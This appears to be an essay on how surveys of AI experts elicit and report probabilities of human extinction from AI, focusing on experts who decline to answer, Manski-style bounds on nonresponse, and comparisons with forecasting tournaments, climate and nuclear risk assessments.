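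The answers about control are harder to explain. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about control gave a median twice as high as those asked the general question. In 2022, too, the median was 5% among the 149 people who answered the general question and 10% among the 162 who answered the one about control. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. These results are some evidence for the view of an expert who declines because she suspects her answer would depend on the wording.

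None of these wordings is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it wanted to cover any outcome that amounted to the end of humanity, and it acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some participants mentioned other disasters in their written comments. A researcher could have answered 5% without having any estimate of the probability of extinction itself.

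### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked about extinction itself. Its participants spent months on the questions, while AI Impacts' respondents spent minutes. They received background material, explained their forecasts in writing and argued about them in teams, and they could earn money for persuading others. Everyone had to give numbers, so experts who refused couldn't take part and the results contain no refusals. The participants also probably included few people who think extinction can't be forecast, since they had agreed to spend months forecasting it.

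The AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The ratio between the two medians depends heavily on the deadline.

| Median chance of extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
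| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The difference in percentage points instead grows, from about 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. A writer can therefore make the two groups look far apart by citing the ratio for 2030 or the difference for 2100.

Only 29 AI experts answered, so their median is uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters', which overlap slightly. The experts seem to have been more worried, but "eight times" is a rough figure.

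The median estimates for 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, but the disagreement within each group was much larger than the gap between them. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Nearly all the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower figures. For 2030, the experts' answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

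Some of that spread may come from making everyone answer. An expert who believes only that the chance is between 0.001% and 20% still has to choose a figure in the tournament, and she might choose 0.05% one day and 5% the next without having changed her mind. Her entry would look like a firm disagreement with her colleagues. A zero is also ambiguous, since the forecaster may think that extinction is impossible, think that the chance is too small to be worth typing out, or have little patience with the question.

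Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even with money at stake. This makes it less likely that the experts and superforecasters disagreed only because one group hadn't heard the other's reasons. It also counts against the idea that an expert who declines to give a number just needs more time. She might eventually settle on one, but the participants' experience suggests that it would depend on her initial views.

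### The institute's current panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, which Narayanan advises. In 2026 the panel forecast a 0.3% chance by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050, of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a billion deaths. Extinction would have to be less likely than that, so these figures are upper limits on the probability of extinction that the typical member could consistently give for the same dates, not estimates of it.

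A median leaves out an important figure, the number of members who saw the question and gave no answer. If members can skip questions, a standing panel is a particularly good place to look for refusals, because the same people answer many surveys. Someone who forecasts AI's test scores every few months but always leaves the catastrophe question blank is treating that question differently from the rest, for reasons beyond a lack of time or hostility to forecasting. The panel would probably still understate how common such people are, since anyone who joins has already agreed to forecast.

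### Questions that need no probability

Researchers can avoid the problem by not asking for a number. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presented them with the standard arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and asked what they thought. In an interview, an expert can say that a question makes no sense and explain why. But researchers have to interpret what each person meant before they can tally the answers.

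For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and rewrote the nine most important as statements. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and asked them to rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 10% (111 people) replied.

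Of those who answered, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These percentages add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a researcher who thinks the risk is 2% may believe that Hubinger overstates it and also that her colleagues should take it seriously.

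An expert who calls the risk "overstated" doesn't reveal how large she thinks it is, because her answer depends on whose statements she has in mind. An expert who puts the probability at 20% could say that Yudkowsky overstates the danger, and one who puts it at one in a million could say that nearly everybody does. An expert who refuses to put any limit on the probability could agree that the risk is overstated only if she meant that people claim more certainty than they have.

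Field didn't include a statement that nobody can estimate the risk, so an expert who holds that view had no matching statement to agree with. She could choose the middle of the scale, but so could someone who had thought hard about the question and settled on a middle position. The view may not have come up often enough in Gates's interviews to be among the nine statements, or it may come up mainly when an interviewer asks for a percentage.

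Field's breakdown by occupation also covers fewer people than his 111 respondents. He reports that 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. Those percentages can't come from 111 people, but they fit 86 exactly, so about 25 respondents seem to have left that question blank. The average ratings he gives for safety researchers fit a group of only seven. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

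Other surveys have also asked about AI's future without requiring a number. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 327 natural language processing researchers, in which 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question suits people who dislike giving numbers, but the result is hard to interpret because one researcher may call a 1% chance plausible and another may not. In another survey, 72% of 216 computer science professors were at least somewhat optimistic about where AI will end up.

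In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Knowing that an expert is optimistic is therefore little help in guessing whether they would put the chance that high.

Questions about concern have a similar weakness. AI Impacts asked 1,345 participants how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues point out that people may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and the answers don't show which. An expert with no probability in mind can still answer honestly, but her answer won't help anyone who wants to know the probability of extinction.

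### Choosing from a list of ranges

A third way to ask is to offer ranges, so that an expert can answer without claiming to know the exact figure. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a talk at Harvard based on their book. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the talk. About 180 people came, of whom 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. The researchers could match the responses of 89 people who completed both.

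Audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it. They had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers or the public. Ten of the 89 described their knowledge of the arguments as expert level. Two of those ten lowered their estimates afterwards and none raised theirs, but the group is too small to show anything about experts.

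The lowest range respondents could choose was "Under 5%", described as "very unlikely or impossible". An expert who won't choose between one in a thousand and one in a million can honestly tick that box, which gives an upper limit for her estimate. Many people who say they can't give a number might be willing to give this limit.

The disadvantage is that the answers don't distinguish between people below 5%. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a person who thinks extinction is impossible counts as 2.5%. That made little difference with this audience, whose average was about 50%. But most of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would have ticked "Under 5%" and been counted as 2.5%, more than six times their group's actual median.

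The audience also rated their confidence in their answers on a five-point scale. The lowest point was "Not at all confident (pure guess)", so people could give a figure and call it a guess. The average rating rose from 2.72 before the talk to 3.02 after it, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Listeners can't usually learn enough in an hour to be very confident about human extinction, so some of that confidence probably came from the speaker.

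The seven choices didn't include "Don't know", and people could choose only one range. An expert who puts the chance somewhere between 0.001% and 20% would have had trouble answering, because her belief covers both "Under 5%" and "5–20%". Organisers could fix this by asking people to tick every range they can't rule out. She would tick two boxes, someone who thinks the chance is negligible would tick one, and organisers could count anyone who ticked all seven as declining to give an estimate.

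## How to count refusals when expert groups are compared

Organisers who know how many experts declined to give an estimate still have to decide how to count them. For example, in a hypothetical survey of 100 AI experts, 30 decline to put any figure or limit on the chance that AI causes human extinction this century.

| Answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 25 |
| 25% | 15 |
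| Refused | 30 |

The 70 people who answered gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 7.4%. Both figures leave out nearly a third of the people asked, but most summaries would report one of them as the view of AI experts.

### When leaving refusers out does no harm

Leaving out the 30 who refused is harmless if they would have given the same spread of answers as the 70 who answered. That could happen if people refused for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk, such as an employer's ban on answering surveys. Statisticians call answers "missing at random" if the two groups would match after adjusting for facts known about everyone, such as job or age. For example, professors might refuse more often than engineers, but within each job, those who refuse might have the same range of views as those who answer. Researchers can then correct for the refusals by giving the professors' answers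 extra weight.

That correction fails when experts' willingness to answer depends on the answer they would have given, as when worried and unworried experts refuse at different rates. In the invented survey, 30 unworried experts said 1% or less and 40 worried experts said 5% or more. If 40% of unworried experts and 20% of worried experts refused, each group had 50 people, including those who refused. The median of all 100 would then fall between 1% and 5%.

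| Refusal rate among unworried experts | Among worried experts | Median of all 100 | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 20% | Between 1% and 5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 8.6% |

The organisers would see the same 70 answers in every row, so they couldn't tell from the answers which row was true. The economists Horowitz and Manski (1995) stress in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* that any assumption about missing answers is untestable for this reason. They complain that other researchers have focused almost entirely on best cases, in which strong assumptions remove the problem.

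The median stays at 5% unless at least 20 of the 30 refusers would have said less than 5%. Only 43% of the people who answered gave an estimate that low, so the median would fall only if the refusers were considerably less worried than their colleagues.

### Four treatments

Dropping refusers is the usual practice, and pollsters do it too. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) discusses a summer 2024 New York Times poll in which 49% of respondents backed Donald Trump. The conventional method drops everyone who didn't name one of the two main candidates, which raises his share to 54.4%. A reader who sees only the higher figure can't tell that it leaves out a tenth of the respondents.

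Coding refusers as zero lowers the invented survey's median from 5% to 1% and its mean from 7.4% to 5.2%. The argument for doing so is that, among well-known people, those who doubt the danger seem less willing to give figures than those who fear it. Marcus, for example, has called extinction pretty unlikely without giving a number. If experts in general behave the same way, the median of those who answer is too high. But "pretty unlikely" isn't zero, and this coding also treats people who said they didn't know as certain that AI won't cause extinction.

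A researcher can instead guess the missing answers from those of similar respondents, which is called imputation. Suppose the 70 people who answered are 50 academics with a mean of 4.6% and 20 safety researchers with a mean of 14.6%. Suppose also that all 30 refusers are academics. Giving the refusers the same spread of answers as the other academics leaves the median at 5% and lowers the mean to 6.6%.

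The result depends on which similarities the researcher uses. Job is an obvious choice, because Field found large differences between safety researchers and everyone else. He also found that the least concerned people in his survey were the least familiar with AI safety ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. A researcher who matched only on job would miss this. Matching on both job and familiarity still wouldn't help if academics who think the question is baseless differ from equally well-read academics who answer it.

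Horowitz and Manski show how such a correction can go wrong unnoticed. A long-running American survey tried to find out whether 6,812 people had jobs in 1991. It got answers from 5,556, of whom 78% were employed. The survey's weights, meant to correct for missing people, raised the estimate to 79.6%. That estimate is right only if 86.7% of the people who didn't answer had jobs. Anyone using the weights was therefore assuming, probably without knowing it, that people who didn't answer were more likely to have jobs than people who did, although other researchers had found that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to have jobs than people who stayed in.

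The remaining option is to report refusers as a separate group: "70 experts gave a figure, with a median of 5%, and 30 declined." This assumes nothing about what the 30 think, but it gives journalists no single number for all 100 experts, so they will probably print the 5% and leave out the refusals. The group of 30 may also include people who share only a dislike of the question.

### Manski's bounds

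Researchers can avoid guessing the missing answers by calculating the lowest and highest results those answers could produce. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey did this in 1954 when they examined Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour, but few statisticians followed them. Cochran had found such limits too wide to be useful. Manski revived the method decades later, and the limits are now usually named after him.

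Write $r$ for the share of experts who refuse and $m$ for the mean of the rest, both as fractions. Filling in every refuser at 0% and then at 100% gives

$$(1-r)\,m \;\le\; \text{mean of everyone} \;\le\; (1-r)\,m + r.$$

In the invented survey, $r$ is 0.3 and $m$ is 0.074, so the mean of all 100 experts lies between 5.2% and 35.2%. The gap between these limits always equals the share who refused, here 30 percentage points. Asking more people narrows it only if a larger share of them answer.

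The median does much better. With the refusers at 0%, the 50th and 51st lowest answers are both 1%. With the refusers at 100%, both are 5%. So the median of all 100 lies between 1% and 5% whatever the refusers think. In general, as long as fewer than half refuse, it lies between the answers found at the fractions

$$\frac{0.5-r}{1-r} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.5}{1-r}$$

of the way up the list of people who answered. With 30% refusing, those are the 29th and 71st percentiles. Once half or more refuse, the missing people could put the median anywhere.

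Some forecasters prefer to average odds on a logarithmic scale, so that one very high answer doesn't dominate the rest. This makes refusals a bigger problem, because log-odds have no lowest or highest value. A single missing answer could move the average by any amount in either direction, and counting a refusal as a probability of zero makes the average minus infinity. The lecture notes *Partial Identification* cite Manski's result that researchers can still put limits on medians and other percentiles when a quantity has no natural limits. This is a good reason to compare groups by their medians when some people have refused.

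In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 5% of participants gave no usable answer to the extinction question. If they were spread evenly over the three wordings, the mean for the most widely used one, published as 16.2%, could be anywhere from about 15% to 20%, depending on what they would have answered. But AI Impacts had contacted 18,459 people with working addresses, and exactly one in seven gave a probability. Without any assumption about the rest, the limits for all those researchers are too wide to be useful, since the mean could be anything from 2% to 88% and the median anything from 0% to 100%.

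Nonresponse is an even bigger problem in election polls. The New York Times called more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 responses, a response rate of about 1.4%. Dominitz and Manski's formula puts Trump's share of all registered voters between 0.7% and 99.4%. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in who answered, not any systematic difference between those people and everyone else.

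The limits show how much of a result comes from answers and how much from assumptions, but not which values are likely. Nobody believes that Trump might have had 0.7% of the vote, or that all 30 refusers in the invented survey are certain of extinction. Dominitz and Manski recommend that pollsters who know nothing about the missing people report the midpoint of the limits, because this minimizes the largest possible error. For the mean in the invented survey, the midpoint is 20.2%, nearly three times the mean of those who answered. It is that high only because the method gives a possible answer of 100% from a refuser the same weight as one of 0%, so it would be a bad headline figure for a survey about extinction.

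Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, criticises government agencies for publishing single figures that assume nonrespondents are much like respondents. He has also explored weaker assumptions. A researcher might assume, for instance, that the refusers' mean is between half and twice that of the people who answered. The mean for all 100 experts then lies between 6.3% and 9.7%. Because the assumption is stated, readers who disagree with it can substitute their own.

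A follow-up question can help more than any of these assumptions. According to *Bounds on Quantiles in the Presence of Full and Partial Item Nonresponse*, asking people to choose a category after they decline to give a figure reduces the number of missing answers and provides partial information about the rest. Survey organisers often do this for income. Suppose the 30 refusers are asked whether they would accept "under 1%", and 21 say yes. The median for all 100 experts is then exactly 1%, whatever the other nine believe, and the mean can't exceed 14.4%. The 21 are also not refusers in the sense used here, because they have accepted a limit.

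### The gap between AI experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their forecasting records, with experts, whom they chose for their subjects, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters had to give hundreds of probabilities to earn that status, but a computer scientist can reach the top of her field without ever giving one.

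The record requirement therefore excluded people who dislike putting numbers on the future from the superforecaster group before the tournament began. It excluded no AI experts, but those who disliked giving numbers had good reason not to take part. The published median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Because the first figure comes only from AI experts willing to forecast for months, the gap may not hold for AI experts in general.

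If roughly 13 to 15 missing AI experts were added, all with estimates close to zero, the experts' median would fall to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The exact number depends on the individual answers near the original group's lower quartile. Suppose 14 joined the original 29. The median of the 43 answers would be the 22nd lowest, and because the newcomers would fill the bottom 14 places, that would be the eighth lowest of the original answers. The original group's lower quartile, 0.25%, falls at about that position, so the experts' median would be slightly below the superforecasters'.

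Fourteen people would make up a third of the enlarged group, though they are few compared with all AI researchers. If the 14 experts who stayed away had instead been very worried, adding them would raise the median to the original upper quartile, 12%, which is about 32 times the superforecasters' figure rather than eight times. The range from 0.25% to 12% is only a little wider than the 95% confidence interval for the median of the 29 experts.

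This calculation tests how sensitive the gap is, but it isn't evidence that anyone was left out. AI Impacts' much larger surveys, which had medians of 5% or 10%, suggest that the tournament's experts weren't unusually alarmed. This is only weak evidence, because the surveys asked a broader question and had a low response rate.

Some people who do give forecasts also hold near-zero views. In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for existential risk from AI, agreed to estimate the chance of catastrophe by 2070 and gave 0.00002%. At least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave a lower probability than that for extinction by 2100. If many sceptics like Thorstad had joined the AI experts, the two groups might have looked much more alike, with wide disagreement within each.

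The comparison would be fairer if both groups had the same chance to decline. Some superforecasters may also think extinction is one of the few questions they can't forecast, but the tournament had no way to count them.

### What a forced answer measures

An expert who declines to estimate the probability of extinction may not have one in mind until someone makes her produce it. All of these methods may therefore be wrong to treat her probability as an existing fact that the researcher lacks, like the income of someone who won't discuss money.

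Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of 50%. This happened when people had to supply their own number, but not when they chose from a scale with the options written out. Some people were apparently using 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", an expression for having no idea.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, considered how analysts might redistribute the surplus answers at 50%. Asking people what they meant is safer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying within ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. The researchers expected 50% to mean "don't know" more often than other answers, especially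 among people with little education or numerical skill.

Machine learning researchers are good with numbers, so they may be less likely to write 50% when they mean "no idea". An expert who does give 50% may also mean it, as Alexander would if he knew nothing about AI. But researchers under pressure to answer could have other defaults, which would affect the results differently. Suppose 10 of the 30 refusers in the invented survey give in and type a number without having learned anything more about AI. If they all type 50, the mean rises from 7.4% to 12.8% and the median stays at 5%. If they all type 0, the mean falls only to 6.5%, but the median drops to 3%.

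A broader claim is that many machine learning researchers have no settled probability of extinction before somebody asks. On this view, they don't seriously consider extinction in their ordinary thinking, so their survey answers are weak evidence of what they think. That would explain why most of the field carries on as if it didn't believe the risk was high, even though nearly half of the people who answered AI Impacts' most widely used wording in 2023 put it at 10% or more. But people often fail to act on beliefs they do hold, particularly when nobody around them seems worried, and that could also explain the field's behavior.

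AI Impacts got higher medians when it mentioned losing control of AI. That is better evidence, though the medians came from different people answering different questions. A better test would be to ask the same researcher the question in two ways, several weeks apart. If she says 5% and then 0.1%, and can't say what changed her mind, neither figure deserves much weight.

An answer worked out on the spot can still be useful if the expert would reach roughly the same one each time she reasoned it through. Few people know what 17 times 24 is until someone asks, but anyone who calculates it correctly will get 408 every time. The tournament's participants mostly kept their views through months of argument, so at least some people's answers are stable.

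If a refuser has no probability, Manski's limits still apply, but only to the figures the organisers would have collected if everyone had answered, which are less interesting. Leaving her out then doesn't distort the result, because no opinion is missing. But it would be a mistake to call the median of the others "what AI experts believe" when nearly a third of the experts have no belief definite enough to count. The other 70 may have improvised their figures just as much as she would have, and the organisers should check that too.

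### A way to report refusals

The main remedy is to ask experts who decline to give a probability why they declined. Baruch Fischhoff, who has spent much of his career asking experts for probabilities, lists several reasons in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Some experts think a number would imply too much precision, or that listeners would misunderstand it. Some fear criticism. Others have never learned how to express their uncertainty, and some object in principle because they think only repeated events have probabilities.

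An organiser who records why an expert declined can choose a suitable way to follow up. An expert who worries about false precision may accept a range. One who fears criticism may answer anonymously, and one who has never learned to express uncertainty may be able to do so if an interviewer shows her how. Someone who objects in principle may still say whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction this century.

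Fischhoff recommends asking experts for the lowest and highest values they consider possible, with some values in between. He is less sympathetic to refusals than Narayanan and Kapoor are. He thinks decision makers need numbers, or words with agreed numerical meanings, whatever the merits of the argument about repeated events. He also thinks experts who insist on vague words are putting their own preferences ahead of that need.

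Words without agreed meanings cause trouble. In 1951, American intelligence officials all agreed to call a Soviet-backed invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what probability they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Organisers should keep near-zero answers separate from refusals. A 2007 American intelligence assessment of Iraq made a similar distinction. It used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event that was serious enough to mention, and "may be" or "suggest" when the analysts couldn't assess the likelihood because information was missing, sketchy or fragmentary. The distinction is right, but the wording was poor, because hardly any reader will take "may be" to mean that the analysts have no estimate.

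An expert who calls the chance negligible without giving a figure can still count towards a median, because the organisers need to know only that her estimate would fall below it. To include her in an arithmetic mean, they would have to invent a number, but almost any tiny one would do, because replacing 0.01% with 0.0001% hardly changes the result. A geometric mean is much more sensitive to that choice, so the results should list her separately to show readers who want one that someone has to choose a number for her.

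Finally, organisers should publish the counts. For the invented survey with its follow-up question, the report could fit in two sentences: "Of 100 experts who saw the question, 70 gave a figure, 21 gave none but accepted 'under 1%', and 9 declined every limit. The median for all 100 is 1%." Anyone who objects to that median has enough information to recalculate it. The organisers should also state how many people they invited, because refusing to take part can hide experts' views as much as refusing to answer does.

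### How climate and nuclear researchers handle it

Since 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has told its authors how to express uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) told them to decide early where a chapter might need to describe a range of views. *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary from the Swiss academy of sciences (SCNAT), describes separate scales for confidence, which depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and for likelihood, which is a probability.

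A climate author can therefore say that she has low confidence in a finding without inventing a probability for it. Surveys about AI could likewise let an expert rate the evidence as very poor and leave the likelihood blank. But the lowest term on the climate scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it couldn't distinguish Booch from someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 200. The panel's authors also write each chapter together, so the agreed text may not show that one of them refused to give a probability.

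Nuclear war is a closer match for AI extinction because it too has little historical record. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, gives no probability of nuclear war, because estimating it was outside the study's scope. It concludes that there is little direct evidence for calculating that probability, and that analysts often have only expert judgment to rely on for some parts of the problem.

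The National Academies committee largely agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the value of a single figure. It wrote that an overall estimate "may have little or no policy relevance" because the uncertainties are so large. But it thought officials could still learn a lot from laying out the possible routes to war and identifying which gaps in the evidence could be filled. It listed seven kinds of route, including accidental launches and wars that start because of false information.

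The National Academies committee also discussed methods that suit people who won't give an exact number. An analyst can set extreme upper and lower limits on the chance of a nuclear incident and then narrow them step by step. Or she can compare options, since the committee said relative risks may be more useful and easier to communicate than absolute ones. Nuclear analysts can break the problem into questions they have data on, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing picks up radiation. AI researchers have fewer questions like that, so their comparisons of safety rules would depend more on judgment.

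Neither example offers a ready-made way to count refusals, because climate authors and nuclear analysts mostly write as committees, and a reader can't tell how many members thought a probability would be meaningless. Surveys of AI experts could improve on both by publishing that number.

### What this would cost

A polite way to decline could attract people who don't want to answer. A company executive who would once have had to say "5%" or look evasive could tick "no reliable basis for an estimate" and look rigorous. Each extra percentage point of refusals also widens the gap between Manski's limits for the mean by one point. If adding this option raised refusals from 5% to 30%, readers would learn much less about the group from the results, even though the organisers had been more honest.

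Experts can also mislead people by not giving a number. In 2005, when experts feared an avian flu pandemic, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked public health specialists how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff suspects that they had noticed how concerned the specialists were and assumed that the probability must be high. News coverage rarely gave a number that could have corrected them. When an AI expert declines to give a figure, people may likewise guess too high if the expert sounds grave, or too low if the expert sounds amused.

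There are smaller drawbacks too. Follow-up questions make a survey longer, which may lead people to quit before the end. In a panel of 29 experts, a published reason for refusing could identify the person who gave it. Campaigners on either side could also claim that the refusers agree with them, though they already do this with the people missing from current results.

Organisers could find out how much evasion the box causes by offering it to a random half of the participants and requiring the others to give a number. Because chance decides who goes into which half, the two halves should contain the same mix of people. Suppose that 30% decline in the half with the box and the rest have a mean of 7.4%, while the half without it has a mean of 6%. If the people who answer in both conditions give the same figures either way, the average forced answer from those who would have declined is

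$$\frac{6 - 0.7 \times 7.4}{0.3} \approx 2.7\%.$$

A figure that low would suggest that dropping refusers makes experts look more worried than they are. But it would still be an average of forced answers, with all their faults, and a small survey would measure it very roughly. It would also exclude people like Dietterich, who read the questions and never start answering.
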